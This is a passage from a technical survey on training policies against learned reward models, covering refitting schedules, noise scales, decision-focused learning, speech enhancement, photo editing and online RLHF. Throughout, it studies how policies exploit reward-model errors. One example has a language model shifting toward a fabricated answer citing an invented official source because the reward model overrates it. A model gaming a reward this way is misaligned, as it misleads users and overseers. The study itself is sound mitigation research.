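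For other policies, including language models, the gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the policy's parameters replaces z/σ. This gradient also averages to zero over the policy's outputs, so constant errors still cancel. The remaining error is the covariance between δ and the gradient, measured on outputs drawn from the current policy.

### A straight-line reward model

Suppose the true reward for an output y is −(y − 1)², so the best output is 1. The policy's outputs have mean μ, which starts at 0, and standard deviation σ = 0.5, so its expected true reward is −(μ − 1)² − 0.25. The reward model is a straight line fitted by least squares to many labelled outputs from the current policy, and its slope is 2(1 − μ). Each training step adds 0.25 times the slope to μ.

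| Step | μ, no refitting | Reward-model score | True reward | μ, refitting each step | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 0 | −1.250 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0.5 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.313 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.50 | 0.875 | −0.266 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.75 | −1.25 | 0.938 | −0.254 |

Without refitting, the slope stays at 2 and the policy moves past the best output. By step 4 it has lost all its gains, yet the reward model predicts a score of 2.75 on a task where no output can score above 0. With refitting, the slope shrinks as the policy approaches 1, and each step halves the remaining distance.

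A straight line is a poor model of a curved reward, but here it gives the right gradient for μ because its error, δ = σ²(z² − 1), is uncorrelated with z. The gradient error is zero, although the bound would allow 0.71. Least squares always leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the terms in the model, so any least-squares model that includes a term in z gives the right gradient for μ at the point where the designer fitted it.

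In Hüttenrauch and Neumann's general version, the policy is a Gaussian and the reward model contains linear and quadratic terms, known as compatible features. The fitted coefficients then give the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient rescaled to account for how much each parameter changes the distribution. This result is exact in expectation only if the labelled samples come from the current policy. Hüttenrauch and Neumann reuse older samples to reduce labelling and sometimes clip extreme scores, so their updates are approximate.

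The guarantee no longer holds once the policy moves. If μ shifts by Δ while σ stays the same, the coverage coefficient from the previous section is exp(Δ²/2σ²). In the run without refitting, this coefficient is 1.6 after one step and about 3,000 after four. The reward model overrates the policy by exactly Δ² in this example, which is 0.25 after one step and 4 after four.

### Choosing the noise scale

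A small σ makes the reward model's task easier but leaves less signal to learn from. If each label has random error with standard deviation τ, the slope of a line fitted to n labels has a standard error of roughly τ/(σ√n). With τ = 0.2 and 100 labels, this is 0.04 when σ is 0.5 but 0.4 when σ is 0.05. If σ is ten times smaller, an equally accurate slope requires 100 times as many labels.

Very small perturbations also fail when the true reward is a step function. Many metrics are counts, so a tiny change usually doesn't change the score, and the labels show no slope. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (Signorelli and Lombardi, 2025) uses Gaussian noise to replace such a reward with its local average, which slopes smoothly between levels. Without this smoothing, the average loss was higher on all four of the paper's test problems, though on two of them the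 difference was well within the spread between runs.

A large σ can move the optimum. Suppose the true reward equals y up to y = 1 and drops to zero beyond that. The best output is 1, but a noisy policy with its mean μ at 1 would exceed 1 half the time and get no reward. The best μ is 0.83 when σ is 0.1 and 0.74 when σ is 0.5. These values are right if the finished policy will keep its noise. If the designer plans to remove the noise after training, these values are too low, and σ should shrink as training goes on.

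Shirobokov and colleagues chose the size of their sampling region by trial and error. A half-width of 0.2 worked in every experiment except one, which needed 0.5, and they warn that the optimisation may diverge if the region is too large or too small. Hüttenrauch and Neumann's method adjusts the noise automatically, using a running sum of recent policy steps. If the steps keep pointing the same way, the sum is long and the method increases the noise so the policy can take larger steps. If the steps cancel out, it reduces the noise. The original MORE could only reduce its noise, which made it slow when it started with too little. Starting with little noise is often necessary on a robot, because large random movements can be dangerous.

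The perturbations don't have to match the policy's noise. Let s be the scale of the perturbations and σ the scale of the policy's noise. If s is below about 0.71σ, the coverage coefficient is infinite, because the policy's more extreme outputs are too rare in the labelled data. Perturbations wider than the policy's noise can keep the coefficient lower as the policy moves. After a move of 2σ, the coefficient is 7.4 with s = σ but only 1.6 with s = 2σ. This advantage disappears in high dimensions. With s = 2σ and 100 independent numbers in the output, the coefficient is around a billion before the policy moves, because adding wide noise to every number at once produces outputs that are nearly all unlike the policy's.

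### How far to move before refitting

Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2013), in *KL-based Control of the Learning Schedule for Surrogate Black-Box Optimization*, studied a reward model that only ranks outputs. Its error rate is the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. They proved that when the policy moves, this error rate changes by at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence between the old and new distributions. The constant can be 1 if KL uses natural logarithms. Even then, the bound allows a perfect ranking to become no better than a coin toss at a divergence of 0.25, so a designer who relied on it would refit the reward model almost constantly.

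Loshchilov and colleagues therefore used the theorem only to choose what to measure, and set the limit from experience. When the policy reaches the current KL limit, they collect new labels and check how well the old reward model ranks them before refitting. This check needs no extra labels. A low error rate raises the next limit and a high one lowers it:

log(next limit) = 6 · (0.45 − error rate) / 0.45

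An error rate of 20% gives a KL limit of 28, and one of 45% gives a limit of 1. The formula uses a running average of the error rate because single measurements were noisy. KL adds up over the 20 numbers in each output, so a limit of 28 corresponds to moving each number by only about 1.7 times its noise scale.

On the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley, methods with a reward model needed 2.5 to 3 times fewer true evaluations than the same optimiser without one. The KL rule improved on an earlier rule, which counted training steps, by more than 20%, but the earlier rule did better on functions with many separate peaks.

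If the labels are scores rather than rankings, the designer can compare the improvement that the reward model predicted with the improvement in fresh labels. In the straight-line example, the first step has a predicted gain of 1 and an actual gain of 0.75, which is good enough to continue. Without refitting, the third step also has a predicted gain of 1, but the true reward falls by 0.25. A check at that point would have stopped the policy and triggered a refit.

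Training a new policy for too long on an old reward can cause the same problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that in a glucose-monitoring task, new policies got worse when they were trained on a corrected reward function for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting it. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps.

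### Distant outputs

Local labels contain no information about outputs far from the current policy. Suppose that the true reward in the straight-line example has a second peak of height 5 at y = 10, and that the reward follows this peak instead of the first once y exceeds about 5.2. When the policy has settled near 1, that region is more than eight standard deviations away, so no realistic number of perturbations would reach it. The policy would finish with a reward of about −0.25, even though every label was correct and every refit worked.

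Bad outputs that the reward model overrates are unknown in the same way. Limiting each move protects a policy whose outputs change gradually, but it protects a language model less, because the model can shift probability to a completely different kind of answer without passing through intermediate ones. In the three-answer example, perturbing the correct answer would probably not produce the invented official source, so the designer would have to wait for the policy to produce it and then label it.

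### What the labels cost

One alternative is to train on the true reward without a reward model. The simplest method estimates the gradient by averaging r\* · z/σ over labelled outputs. At the start of the straight-line example, the true gradient is 2. The table shows roughly how many noise-free labels each method needs to estimate it with a standard error of 0.2.

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
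| Averaging r\* · z/σ | 540 |
| The same, after subtracting the mean reward | 260 |
| Slope of a fitted straight line | 60 |
| Fitted quadratic | 3 |

A reward model can save labels even if the designer uses it for only one step, because it accounts for variation that would otherwise act as noise. The quadratic model needs only three labels because the true reward happens to be exactly quadratic.

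More flexible reward models need more labels to fit. Hüttenrauch and Neumann found they needed at least 10% more samples than the reward model has coefficients. For an output with 10 numbers, that means 13 samples for a linear model and 73 for a full quadratic model, and for 100 numbers, 112 and 5,667. They therefore start with a linear model and add quadratic terms once they have enough data.

The larger saving comes from taking several policy steps between refits. Training for T steps with B outputs per step costs T × B labels if every output gets one. Refitting every k steps costs (T/k) × N × M. With 1,000 steps and 256 outputs per step, direct training needs 256,000 labels. Refitting every 20 steps on 100 inputs with 8 perturbations each needs 40,000. But if the policy can only move one step before each refit, the same procedure needs 800,000, so the reward model would more than triple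 the cost. (These settings are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any project.)

Signorelli and Lombardi measured the saving on planning problems. Their policy predicts unknown quantities, such as the weights of items to be packed, and a solver uses the predictions to choose a plan. The true reward is the negative of the plan's regret, which is how much worse the plan is than one based on the correct quantities. Each label therefore requires running the solver, which can be slow.

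One method fits a separate reward model around each training example, using a Gaussian process, a type of regression that also estimates its own uncertainty. When the uncertainty at the current prediction is low, the policy trains on the reward model without a new label. When it is high, the method perturbs the prediction, runs the solver to get a true label, trains the policy directly on that label and adds it to the reward model's data. The method also reuses old labels, giving more weight to those near the current prediction.

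This method used almost ten times fewer solver calls than training on the true reward alone, and its plans were as good or better on all but one of the test problems. The advantage was greatest when the solver was slow. On the largest problem, it finished within the 15-minute limit with an average regret of 1.51, while direct training ran out of time with an average regret of 3.54.

Saving labels sometimes made the results worse. Signorelli and Lombardi normally give each reward model some labelled points before training starts. Leaving these out made the reward models less certain, so the method called the solver about two to seven times as often. On two of the four problems, regret then fell by about half. A method designed for problems with linear costs beat every general-purpose method wherever it applied. A designer who knows the formula for the true reward should therefore use that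 formula before trying to learn the reward from labels.

Shirobokov and colleagues trained a local model of a simulator, took one step using the model's gradient, and retrained the model at the new point. How much this reduced the number of simulator calls depended on the problem. The method needed about a tenth as many calls as methods that averaged rewards weighted by noise, but on an ordinary 10-dimensional problem it was only about as fast as changing each number slightly and measuring the effect. It beat every alternative when the output had many numbers but the reward depended on only a few combinations of them, because the model could learn which combinations mattered. They also used it to design a magnet with 42 adjustable dimensions for a particle-physics experiment. After about 5,000 simulator calls, the design scored about 25% better than one from an earlier optimisation that used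 a similar number.

### A learned reward for robot movements

Pfrommer and colleagues came close to the full procedure in reinforcement learning. Their policy controls a simulated vehicle that steers and accelerates like a unicycle. Given a target position, the policy generates a whole sequence of actions by flow matching, which turns random noise into an output through a series of small steps. They wanted the policy to outperform the deliberately imperfect controller that supplied its training examples.

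They used most of their 30,000 demonstrations to fit a reward model that predicts the true reward from the starting observation and the planned actions. At each training step, the policy proposes ten action sequences for the same situation, random perturbations alter them, and the reward model scores the altered sequences. Training then gives more weight to sequences that scored above the average of the ten. Comparing scores with the average cancels any reward model error that is the same for all sequences in that situation, as in the derivation above.

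Pfrommer and colleagues collect more labels when the true reward on held-out cases fails to improve by at least 0.01 for 50 passes through the data. They reason that the policy has probably started producing actions that the reward model overrates, so they run the current policy in the simulator and add the results to the reward model's training set. They repeat this ten times. Each round enlarges the dataset by 20%, so it ends up about six times its original size.

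The procedure labels perturbed outputs and fits a reward model to them. Pfrommer and colleagues instead label the policy's unperturbed actions and perturb the actions that the reward model scores, so the reward model has to judge perturbed actions after training on unperturbed ones. They did this so that they could try many variations without running each one. They also tested a simpler method that runs and labels the perturbed actions, but it trains the policy directly on the labelled results, without a reward model.

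The version with a reward model did better on all six reward functions tested, and its cost was generally 50% to 85% lower than with imitation of the demonstrations. The largest perturbations matched or improved on smaller ones once the dataset was large. With a reward for stopping at the target, the largest perturbations helped the policy learn to brake, which the original controller never did. The gap between labelled and scored actions evidently didn't prevent learning here, perhaps because the demonstrations already varied widely in speed and steering.

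These results don't show how much the refitting contributed, because Pfrommer and colleagues did not compare it with a reward model fitted only once. Their label counts also cover only training data. If each check used all 300 held-out cases, 50 checks would take 15,000 simulator runs, compared with 5,700 new training examples in the first round. That many extra runs would matter on a real robot, though they are easy to ignore in a simple simulator.

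### When a reward model is worth having

A reward model is most useful when labels are hard to get and nearby outputs have related rewards, so that a few labels help predict the rewards of many outputs. It also helps when the true reward isn't available quickly enough during training. An expert may take days to respond, and a real robot can't return to exactly the same state ten times to compare ten plans.

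A reward model can be useful even when labels are easy to get, because some training methods need the reward's gradient, meaning how the reward changes with each part of the output. A count of objects in a picture doesn't provide one. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two solutions, training a reward model with usable gradients or estimating the gradient from repeated evaluations of the true reward. The paper uses the second because its method is meant to work without any training.

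Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TDM-R1*, used a reward model to train an image generator that produces a picture in only four steps. Standard reinforcement-learning methods can use a score without a gradient, but they made this generator's pictures blurry. In each iteration, Luo and colleagues generate a group of pictures with the current policy, score them all with the exact reward and update the reward model. The generator then trains on the reward model's gradient. Its score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right arrangement, rose from 61% to 92%. The exact reward labels every picture in the group, so the reward model's only benefit is its gradient. The pictures are the generator's ordinary outputs, which vary because of its random starting noise rather than added edits.

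If the designer expects to change the reward later, a model of the environment may be more useful than a reward model. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* (2026) proposes training a fast approximation of a simulator on the data that reinforcement learning already produces, then using it to retrain the policy when the reward changes. A reward model would need new labels at that point because it predicts the old reward.

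A reward model adds little when the true reward is exact and easy to obtain, and the policy can learn from scores alone. Training directly on the true reward requires more labels but avoids reward-model errors that the policy could exploit.

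## Experiments on where to draw the perturbations

The procedure in the previous section perturbs the policy's current outputs. Researchers have often perturbed correct answers instead, because these are available before training starts. Experiments in planning, speech enhancement and photo retouching show when perturbing correct answers works and when it fails.

### Noise around the true values

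The planning problems have the same form as in the previous section, with a policy that predicts unknown quantities and a solver that turns the predictions into a plan. In 2022, Shah and colleagues fitted a separate reward model around each training example before they trained the policy. They called these reward models locally optimised decision losses (LODLs). Choosing which predictions to label seems to require a trained policy, and training the policy requires a reward model. They got around this by assuming that the policy's predictions would end up close to the true values. For each example, they added Gaussian noise to the true values, ran the solver on each noisy copy, and recorded how much worse the resulting plan was than the best one. They then fitted a simple function to these losses, such as a weighted squared error:

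loss(ŷ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here ŷᵢ is a prediction, yᵢ is its true value, and the fitted weight wᵢ measures how much an error in that prediction harms the plan. A quadratic version adds terms of the form (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)(ŷⱼ − yⱼ), which capture errors that do more harm together than separately. "Directed" versions use different weights for predictions that are too high and too low. All these functions are lowest at the true values and have no other low points where training could get stuck. A neural network used in their place isn't guaranteed to have this shape. It did well on two tasks, but on the third its plans were worse than those from random predictions.

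In one task, the policy predicted how likely each of ten users was to click on an advertisement on each of five websites, and the solver picked two websites to advertise on. On a scale where random predictions score 0 and perfect ones score 1, a policy trained on ordinary squared error scored 0.48, while one trained on the quadratic LODL scored 0.93.

Shah and colleagues then measured each reward model's average error both near the true values, where they had drawn the noise, and on the predictions of the policy trained against that model. These are the results for the advertising task, with 500 labels per example.

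| Form of reward model | Error near the true values | Error on the policy's predictions | Plan quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.0096 | 0.0086 | 0.92 |
| Directed quadratic | 0.0106 | 0.0191 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.0094 | 0.0222 | 0.80 |
| Weighted squared error | 0.0104 | 0.0448 | 0.58 |
| Directed weighted squared error | 0.0092 | 0.0558 | 0.50 |

On noisy copies of the true values, the five reward models have almost the same error, and the one with the smallest error produced the worst plans. On the policies' own predictions, the errors differ by a factor of more than six, and their correlation with plan quality is −0.997, compared with 0.17 for the errors near the true values. Five reward models are a small sample, and each was used to train a different policy, so the correlation doesn't prove that the errors caused the bad plans.

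### Cubic Top-K

In *Leaving the Nest*, Shah, Wilder and colleagues (2023) studied Cubic Top-K, a task in which the policy cannot get close to the true values. There are 50 resources, each with a feature x drawn at random between −1 and 1 and a true utility of 10x³ − 6.5x. The policy has to predict utility with a straight line, mx + c, and the solver picks the resource with the highest prediction.

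The plan depends only on whether the line's slope, m, is positive or negative. The resource with the largest x gets the highest prediction if m is positive, and the one with the smallest x gets it if m is negative. True utility is 3.5 at x = 1 and −3.5 at x = −1, so the line should slope upwards. But the line with the smallest squared error has a slope of −0.5, so using it means choosing one of the worst resources. The curve also has a smaller peak, about 2.0 high, near x = −0.5, but no straight line can lead to choosing a resource there.

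A useful reward model for this task has to penalise downward-sloping lines, but adding noise to the true values provides little information about such lines. Unless the noise is very large, it almost never moves a resource with a utility of −3.5 to the top of the ranking, so the labels rarely show what happens when the solver picks such a resource. The resources that do come top are often near x = −0.5, where the curve is flat and many utilities are similar, so the fitted reward model gives too much weight to errors in that area. A line fitted mainly to high values on the left slopes down towards the right, which makes the solver choose a resource near x = −1.

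Shah and colleagues (2023) offer model-based sampling as an alternative. They trained a helper model of the same type as the policy on ordinary squared error, saved its predictions at regular intervals during training, and had the solver label them. They used up to ten helper models and found that high learning rates and many models worked best because they made the samples more varied. In Cubic Top-K, every sample is a straight line, so the labels compare upward and downward slopes directly. The samples are off-policy, since they come from the helpers and the designer collects them only once, but the important property is that the policy could produce them.

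They also made a harder version by changing the utility to 10x³ − 7.5x. Both peaks are now 2.5 high, but the curve is flat near −0.5 and steep near 1, so the best of 50 random resources is nearly always close to −0.5. An upward-sloping line is still the best available policy, but it now scores only about 0.69. The table compares training on squared error, LODLs, and the full 2023 method, called efficient global losses (EGL). In the portfolio task, the policy predicts stock prices and the solver divides an investment among 50 stocks.

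| Method | Labels per example | Hard Cubic Top-K | Cubic Top-K | Advertising | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | none | −0.65 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| LODL | 32 | −0.68 | −0.38 | 0.84 | 0.146 |
| LODL | 2,048 | −0.67 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.154 |
| EGL | 32 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.153 |

On the hard version, LODLs made the policy slope the wrong way in almost every run, and using 64 times as many labels made no difference. The best hand-designed method scored 0.24.

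### How much the choice of samples contributed

EGL differs from LODLs in two ways, so the table above doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. The other change is that a single network sets the weights for all examples from their features, whereas LODLs have separate weights for each example. Separate weights can bias predictions, as *Leaving the Nest* shows with a choice between two people. Person A would gain either 0 or 1 from a resource, with equal probability, and person B would gain 0.55. B should get it, since A's average gain is 0.5. LODLs fitted to each case weight errors about A by 0.39 when A's gain is 0 and by 0.58 when it is 1. A policy that can't tell the two cases apart then predicts 0.58 / (0.39 + 0.58), or about 0.60, for A, so A gets the resource instead of B. EGL removes this bias by giving cases with the same features the same weight.

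Shah and colleagues also tested model-based sampling without the shared network. These are the results for the standard version of Cubic Top-K.

| Form of reward model | Noise around true values, 32 labels | Noise around true values, 2,048 labels | Model-based sampling, 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed quadratic | −0.38 | −0.94 | 0.96 |
| Directed weighted squared error | −0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
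| Quadratic | −0.76 | −0.95 | 0.77 |
| Weighted squared error | −0.95 | −0.96 | 0.77 |

Changing the samples made all four forms of reward model succeed where they had failed. For three of them, collecting more labels around the true values made the plans slightly or much worse, presumably because the reward models then fitted the wrong region more closely.

The choice made much less difference on the other tasks. On the advertising task, model-based sampling raised the score by 0.06 to 0.11 for three forms and lowered it by 0.06 for the plain quadratic. On the portfolio task, no score changed by more than 0.014, which is about the size of the statistical uncertainty.

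The likely reason is that policies for those tasks get close to the true values. Their mean squared error was 0.0004 for stock prices and 0.063 for click rates, compared with 2.36 and 3.02 for the two versions of Cubic Top-K. Errors on different scales are hard to compare, but the Cubic Top-K utilities have variances of 2.37 and 3.04, so the straight line predicted them hardly better than a constant would. Closeness doesn't explain everything, and Shah and colleagues say they don't fully understand why model-based sampling helps on the advertising task.

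Generating better samples took little time in these experiments. On the advertising task, it took about half a second per run, while labelling took 200 seconds with 32 labels per example and more than 10,000 seconds with 2,048. The time saved would be smaller on tasks with a fast solver.

### Later results on planning problems

Adding noise to the true values is impossible when those values are unknown. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Convex Global Loss Network for Decision-Focused Learning*, give the example of a shop deciding how much stock to order. The policy predicts the probability of each level of demand, but the data record only how much customers wanted, not the true probabilities. Even when the true values are known, the designer has to find a suitable noise scale by trial and error.

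Jeon and colleagues therefore used model-based sampling with a more flexible reward model, a neural network designed so that its loss on any example is a convex function of the predictions. They measured regret on a scale from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a very bad one. They used 32 labels per example for the sampled reward models.

| Method | Source of labelled predictions | Stock ordering | Advertising | Portfolio |
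|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction loss | none | 0.242 | 0.513 | 0.189 |
| LODL, directed quadratic | noise around true values | 0.378 | 0.503 | 0.193 |
| EGL, directed quadratic | helper models | 0.369 | 0.492 | 0.256 |
| LANCER | current policy | 0.182 | 0.490 | 0.246 |
| Convex network | helper models | 0.174 | 0.468 | 0.185 |

(The advertising task here is harder than the earlier one, because it includes 500 random click rates that the policy also has to predict.)

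On stock ordering, EGL did almost as badly as LODLs, even though its samples came from helper models. The convex network, trained on the same kind of samples, had less than half of EGL's regret. Jeon and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' flexibility, so good samples evidently can't make up for a reward model that is too simple to fit them.

LANCER (2023) is closer to the full procedure because it alternates between training the policy and refitting a neural-network reward model to the policy's current predictions. It came second on stock ordering but did clearly worse than ordinary prediction training on the portfolio task, so sampling from the current policy didn't guarantee a good result. LANCER also uses a different kind of reward model from EGL, so we can't tell from the comparison how much its samples helped. Jeon and colleagues conclude that their method still depends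 on careful choice of samples.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) still treats LODLs and EGL as a distinct line of work, which recently came to include Signorelli and Lombardi's method. When the reward model is uncertain, they centre the noise on the policy's current prediction. Before training, they collect labels across the whole range of possible predictions, so the reward model starts with some information about distant regions. A training example can also use another example's labels if the two had similar regrets on those initial predictions. They use Gaussian processes because simple convex functions leave an error that no number of labels can remove, which is consistent with the results on stock ordering.

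### Speech enhancement with a fixed reward model

In speech enhancement, the policy takes a recording with background noise and returns a cleaner one. The true reward in the experiments below is PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality), a standard measure that compares the policy's output with the original clean speech and gives a score between −0.5 and 4.5. A computer can calculate PESQ exactly, but its formula is complicated and doesn't provide a gradient for training the policy.

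Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019) trained a neural network called Quality-Net to predict PESQ, then froze it and trained the policy on its gradient. Quality-Net's training data included noisy speech and the output of an existing enhancement model. The policy had already been trained on squared error until it stopped improving. Training on Quality-Net's gradient raised the policy's average PESQ from 2.467 to 2.569 on one dataset and from 2.529 to 2.713 on another. In a blind comparison, 15 listeners also preferred the results.

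These gains came within a few training steps. With longer training, the true PESQ score began to fall while Quality-Net's prediction kept rising. Fu and colleagues attributed this to Quality-Net never having seen speech from the updated policy. They had already limited how sharply Quality-Net's score could change in response to small changes in a recording, which improved the results but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

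### Retraining on the policy's current speech

*MetricGAN* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by retraining the reward model in every round. The policy enhances some recordings, a program calculates their PESQ scores, and the reward model trains on those scores. The policy then trains on the reward model's gradient. The reward model also trains on clean recordings, which have a perfect score by definition. The method adds no noise, so the labelled samples are the policy's latest outputs.

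MetricGAN is named after generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated examples from real ones. An ordinary GAN also trains its discriminator on the policy's current outputs, but it labels all of them as fake, however good they are. Comparing it with MetricGAN therefore gives a rough test of how much the labels matter. On 2,000 test recordings, a policy trained on a simple distance from the clean speech scored 2.033 on average. Adding an ordinary discriminator lowered the score to 2.002, while MetricGAN reached 2.133, so training on current outputs did not help without accurate labels. The two GANs also differed in other ways, because the ordinary one kept the distance loss and its discriminator compared outputs with noisy speech rather than clean speech.

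A separate method that trained on PESQ scores without a reward model reached 2.098. It was sensitive to its settings and had to start from a policy already trained on the distance loss.

It is harder to say how much retraining improved on the fixed Quality-Net. MetricGAN scored 2.86 on the public VoiceBank-DEMAND dataset, while the policy trained on Quality-Net scored 2.713 on what appear to be the same recordings. But the squared-error baseline for this kind of policy scored 2.529 in the Quality-Net paper and 2.71 in a later MetricGAN paper, so the setups evidently differed enough to account for the whole gap between MetricGAN and the Quality-Net policy. Fu and colleagues' observation that the true score fell when Quality-Net stayed fixed is better evidence for retraining.

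### Why older and worse outputs helped

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *MetricGAN+*, got a higher final PESQ score by training the reward model on a random share of the outputs saved from earlier rounds as well as the policy's current outputs. The score was 2.82 with no saved outputs, 3.02 with a 10% share and 3.05 with a 20% share, with no further gain at 30%. They concluded that a reward model trained only on current outputs forgets how PESQ behaves on earlier ones, which makes its gradient less accurate.

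Adding the original noisy recordings to the reward model's training data also raised PESQ, from 2.95 to 3.02 in a separate test. A possible reason for both results is that the reward model needs several labelled outputs for each input (see the previous section). MetricGAN's policy produces only one enhanced version of a recording at a time, so the noisy original, the clean original and older enhanced versions provide the others, much as deliberate perturbations would. Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

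Close, Hain and Goetze (2022), in *MetricGAN+/-*, tried to widen the reward model's range of training examples by adding a second network, a "de-generator", trained to reach a chosen imperfect score instead of the best one. The reward model trains on the outputs of both networks and their true PESQ scores. The results on VoiceBank-DEMAND include two useful controls.

| Reward model's training data | PESQ |
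|---|---|
| Standard MetricGAN+, 20% share of old outputs | 3.05 |
| Standard MetricGAN+, 40% share of old outputs | 3.17 |
| Second network aiming for a perfect score | 3.20 |
| Second network aiming for a score of 0.5 out of 1 | 3.22 |
| Second network aiming for a score of 0.3 out of 1 | 3.04 |

More data and variation between two similar networks seem to explain most of the improvement, which Close and colleagues had expected to come from a wider range of scores. Using a larger share of old outputs gave most of the gain without a second network, and a second network trained to produce perfect speech did nearly as well as the best de-generator. Deliberately worse outputs added at most a few hundredths of a point, and targeting very bad outputs removed the benefit. The result with more old outputs conflicts with Fu and colleagues' finding that raising their share above 20% made no difference.

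The de-generator's advantage over standard MetricGAN+ was larger on recordings from an unfamiliar dataset, where it raised PESQ from 1.54 to 1.76 on real recordings and from 2.14 to 2.38 on simulated ones. Close and colleagues didn't report the two controls on these recordings, so the gain may again come from having more data. The de-generator with the highest PESQ score on VoiceBank-DEMAND also reduced a separate measure of intelligibility from 93.0 to 91.3 out of 100.

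### Photo edits that change one setting at a time

RetouchIQ, the photo-editing system introduced in the first section, trained its reward model on perturbed edits at first and later added the policy's own. Wu and colleagues started from edits that real users had made in professional software. For each one, a language model that can also process images left out or misadjusted some of the important settings. After filtering out any altered version that wasn't clearly worse, they had 10,000 examples, each with an original photograph, a good edit and a bad edit. The reward model learned to describe what a successful edit should achieve and to give the good edit a higher score.

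Wu and colleagues noticed that many of the bad edits changed only one setting, such as exposure or colour temperature. The policy usually changed several at once. A reward model that could detect one wrong setting might therefore incorrectly score an edit that changed several settings, each of which looked reasonable on its own.

Their solution, policy-guided reward training, replaces the perturbed edits with edits by the policy. The reward model first trains on perturbed edits alone, because the policy isn't ready yet. Training then alternates between the two models, and the reward model receives a reward of 1 whenever it scores the user's edit above the policy's edit of the same photograph. This stage used another 5,000 examples.

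To test the change, Wu and colleagues compared three reward models: an off-the-shelf language model, one trained only on perturbed edits, and one also trained on the policy's edits. The last was the most accurate at ranking users' edits above the policy's, and the policy trained against it scored highest on a benchmark of 300 editing requests. This supports their diagnosis, but the best reward model also had more training data. Training another reward model with 5,000 additional perturbed edits instead of the policy's edits would have shown whether the source of the examples mattered or just the number.

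The labels are also weaker than in the speech experiments, where a program scored every output. Wu and colleagues' training objective and accuracy test both assume that the user's edit is always better than the policy's. That is reasonable while the policy is poor, but some of its edits should eventually match or beat the user's, and the reward model would then learn to penalise good edits. Asking people to compare the two edits would avoid the problem but require many more labels.

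The complete system did better than one trained with a fixed rule that compared each result with the user's edit. It scored 7.51 overall, against 6.87 for the fixed rule, on requests to improve quality, 7.31 against 7.04 on changes of style, and 6.65 against 6.51 on local retouching. GLM-4.5V judged the results and had also perturbed the edits and annotated the training data, so the scores may partly reflect its biases. The average pixel difference from the users' edits, which doesn't depend on that judge, was also about 4% to 5% lower in all three categories. These comparisons support using a learned reward but don't isolate the effect of training it on the policy's edits.

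### The wrong centre and the wrong kind

Perturbations can be in the wrong place, as in Cubic Top-K, where the labels covered predictions near the true values but the policy's predictions were far from them. They can also be of the wrong kind, as in RetouchIQ, where single changes gave little information about combinations of changes. Applying single changes to the policy's edit instead of the user's would correct the location but would still give little information about combinations.

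Suppose a photograph is too dark, and the policy can raise the exposure by one step (e = 1), lighten the shadows by one step (s = 1), or do both. Let the true reward be e + s − 3es, where e and s are 0 if the policy doesn't make the change. Either change alone raises the reward from 0 to 1, but both together overexpose the picture and lower the reward to −1. If the designer labels only single changes, es is zero in every example, so the data contain no information about its effect. A reward model that assumes the effects add up will predict a reward of 2 for making both changes, and the policy will learn to make both. Labelling more single changes, or making those changes larger, won't correct this.

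In their 2022 experiments on LODLs, Shah and colleagues tested this directly on the advertising task by perturbing one prediction at a time, two at a time, or all of them. The quadratic reward model, which has terms for pairs of errors, scored 0.77, 0.88 and 0.92 respectively. With only one prediction perturbed, those pair terms are always zero, so the data can't determine their weights. The results varied a lot between runs, and the pattern didn't hold for every reward model. The neural network did best with two predictions perturbed, scoring 0.89, but scored 0.80 with all of them perturbed.

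Changing one number at a time can be enough if the designer refits the reward model after every small step. The gradient at the current output depends only on each number's separate effect, so interactions between numbers matter little until the policy has moved some distance. They matter more when the policy takes many steps between refits, which is also when a reward model saves the most labels.

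Cubic Top-K has both faults, since independent noise on 50 predictions almost never leaves them on a straight line. Correcting the centre would still help, because a little noise around a downward-sloping line would put resources near x = −1 at the top of the ranking, and the labels would show how bad those resources are.

Sampling from the policy, or from similar models, gives perturbations with the right centre and realistic combinations of changes, but the samples may be too alike, as with MetricGAN's single output per recording. For numerical outputs, a designer can measure how the settings vary together across the policy's outputs and draw noise with the same correlations. This adds variety without going back to changing one setting at a time. MORE draws correlated samples automatically because its Gaussian policy already contains those correlations.

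## Retraining the reward model on new labels as the policy changes

A policy that already produces varied outputs doesn't need added noise. A language model given the same prompt twice will often write two different responses, and both are realistic examples of what the reward model will have to score. The designer can label those responses, refit the reward model and continue training. This is the usual form of the remedy for language models, and practitioners call it iterated or online RLHF.

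### The loop

Each round follows the procedure for perturbed predictions, except that the designer samples two or more outputs from the latest policy for each input instead of altering copies of one output. A rater can also choose the best output instead of scoring each one.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) contrasts this loop with fitting a reward model once. With a fixed dataset, the starting policy generates every labelled response, so the reward model doesn't affect its own training data. In the loop, the reward model fitted to the first t − 1 labels shapes the policy that produces output t. If the reward model scores some kind of output too highly, the policy produces more of it, which makes that kind of output more likely to be labelled.

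In the three-answer example, suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers, with both answers in each pair sampled from the same policy. With the starting policy, only about one pair would contain both the correct answer and the fabricated one. After training with β = 4, about 44 pairs would. After training with β = 8, only about three would, because nearly every pair would contain the fabricated answer twice. The designer therefore has to collect labels after the policy has begun to exploit an error but before it has stopped producing anything else.

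### Early evidence for labelling during training

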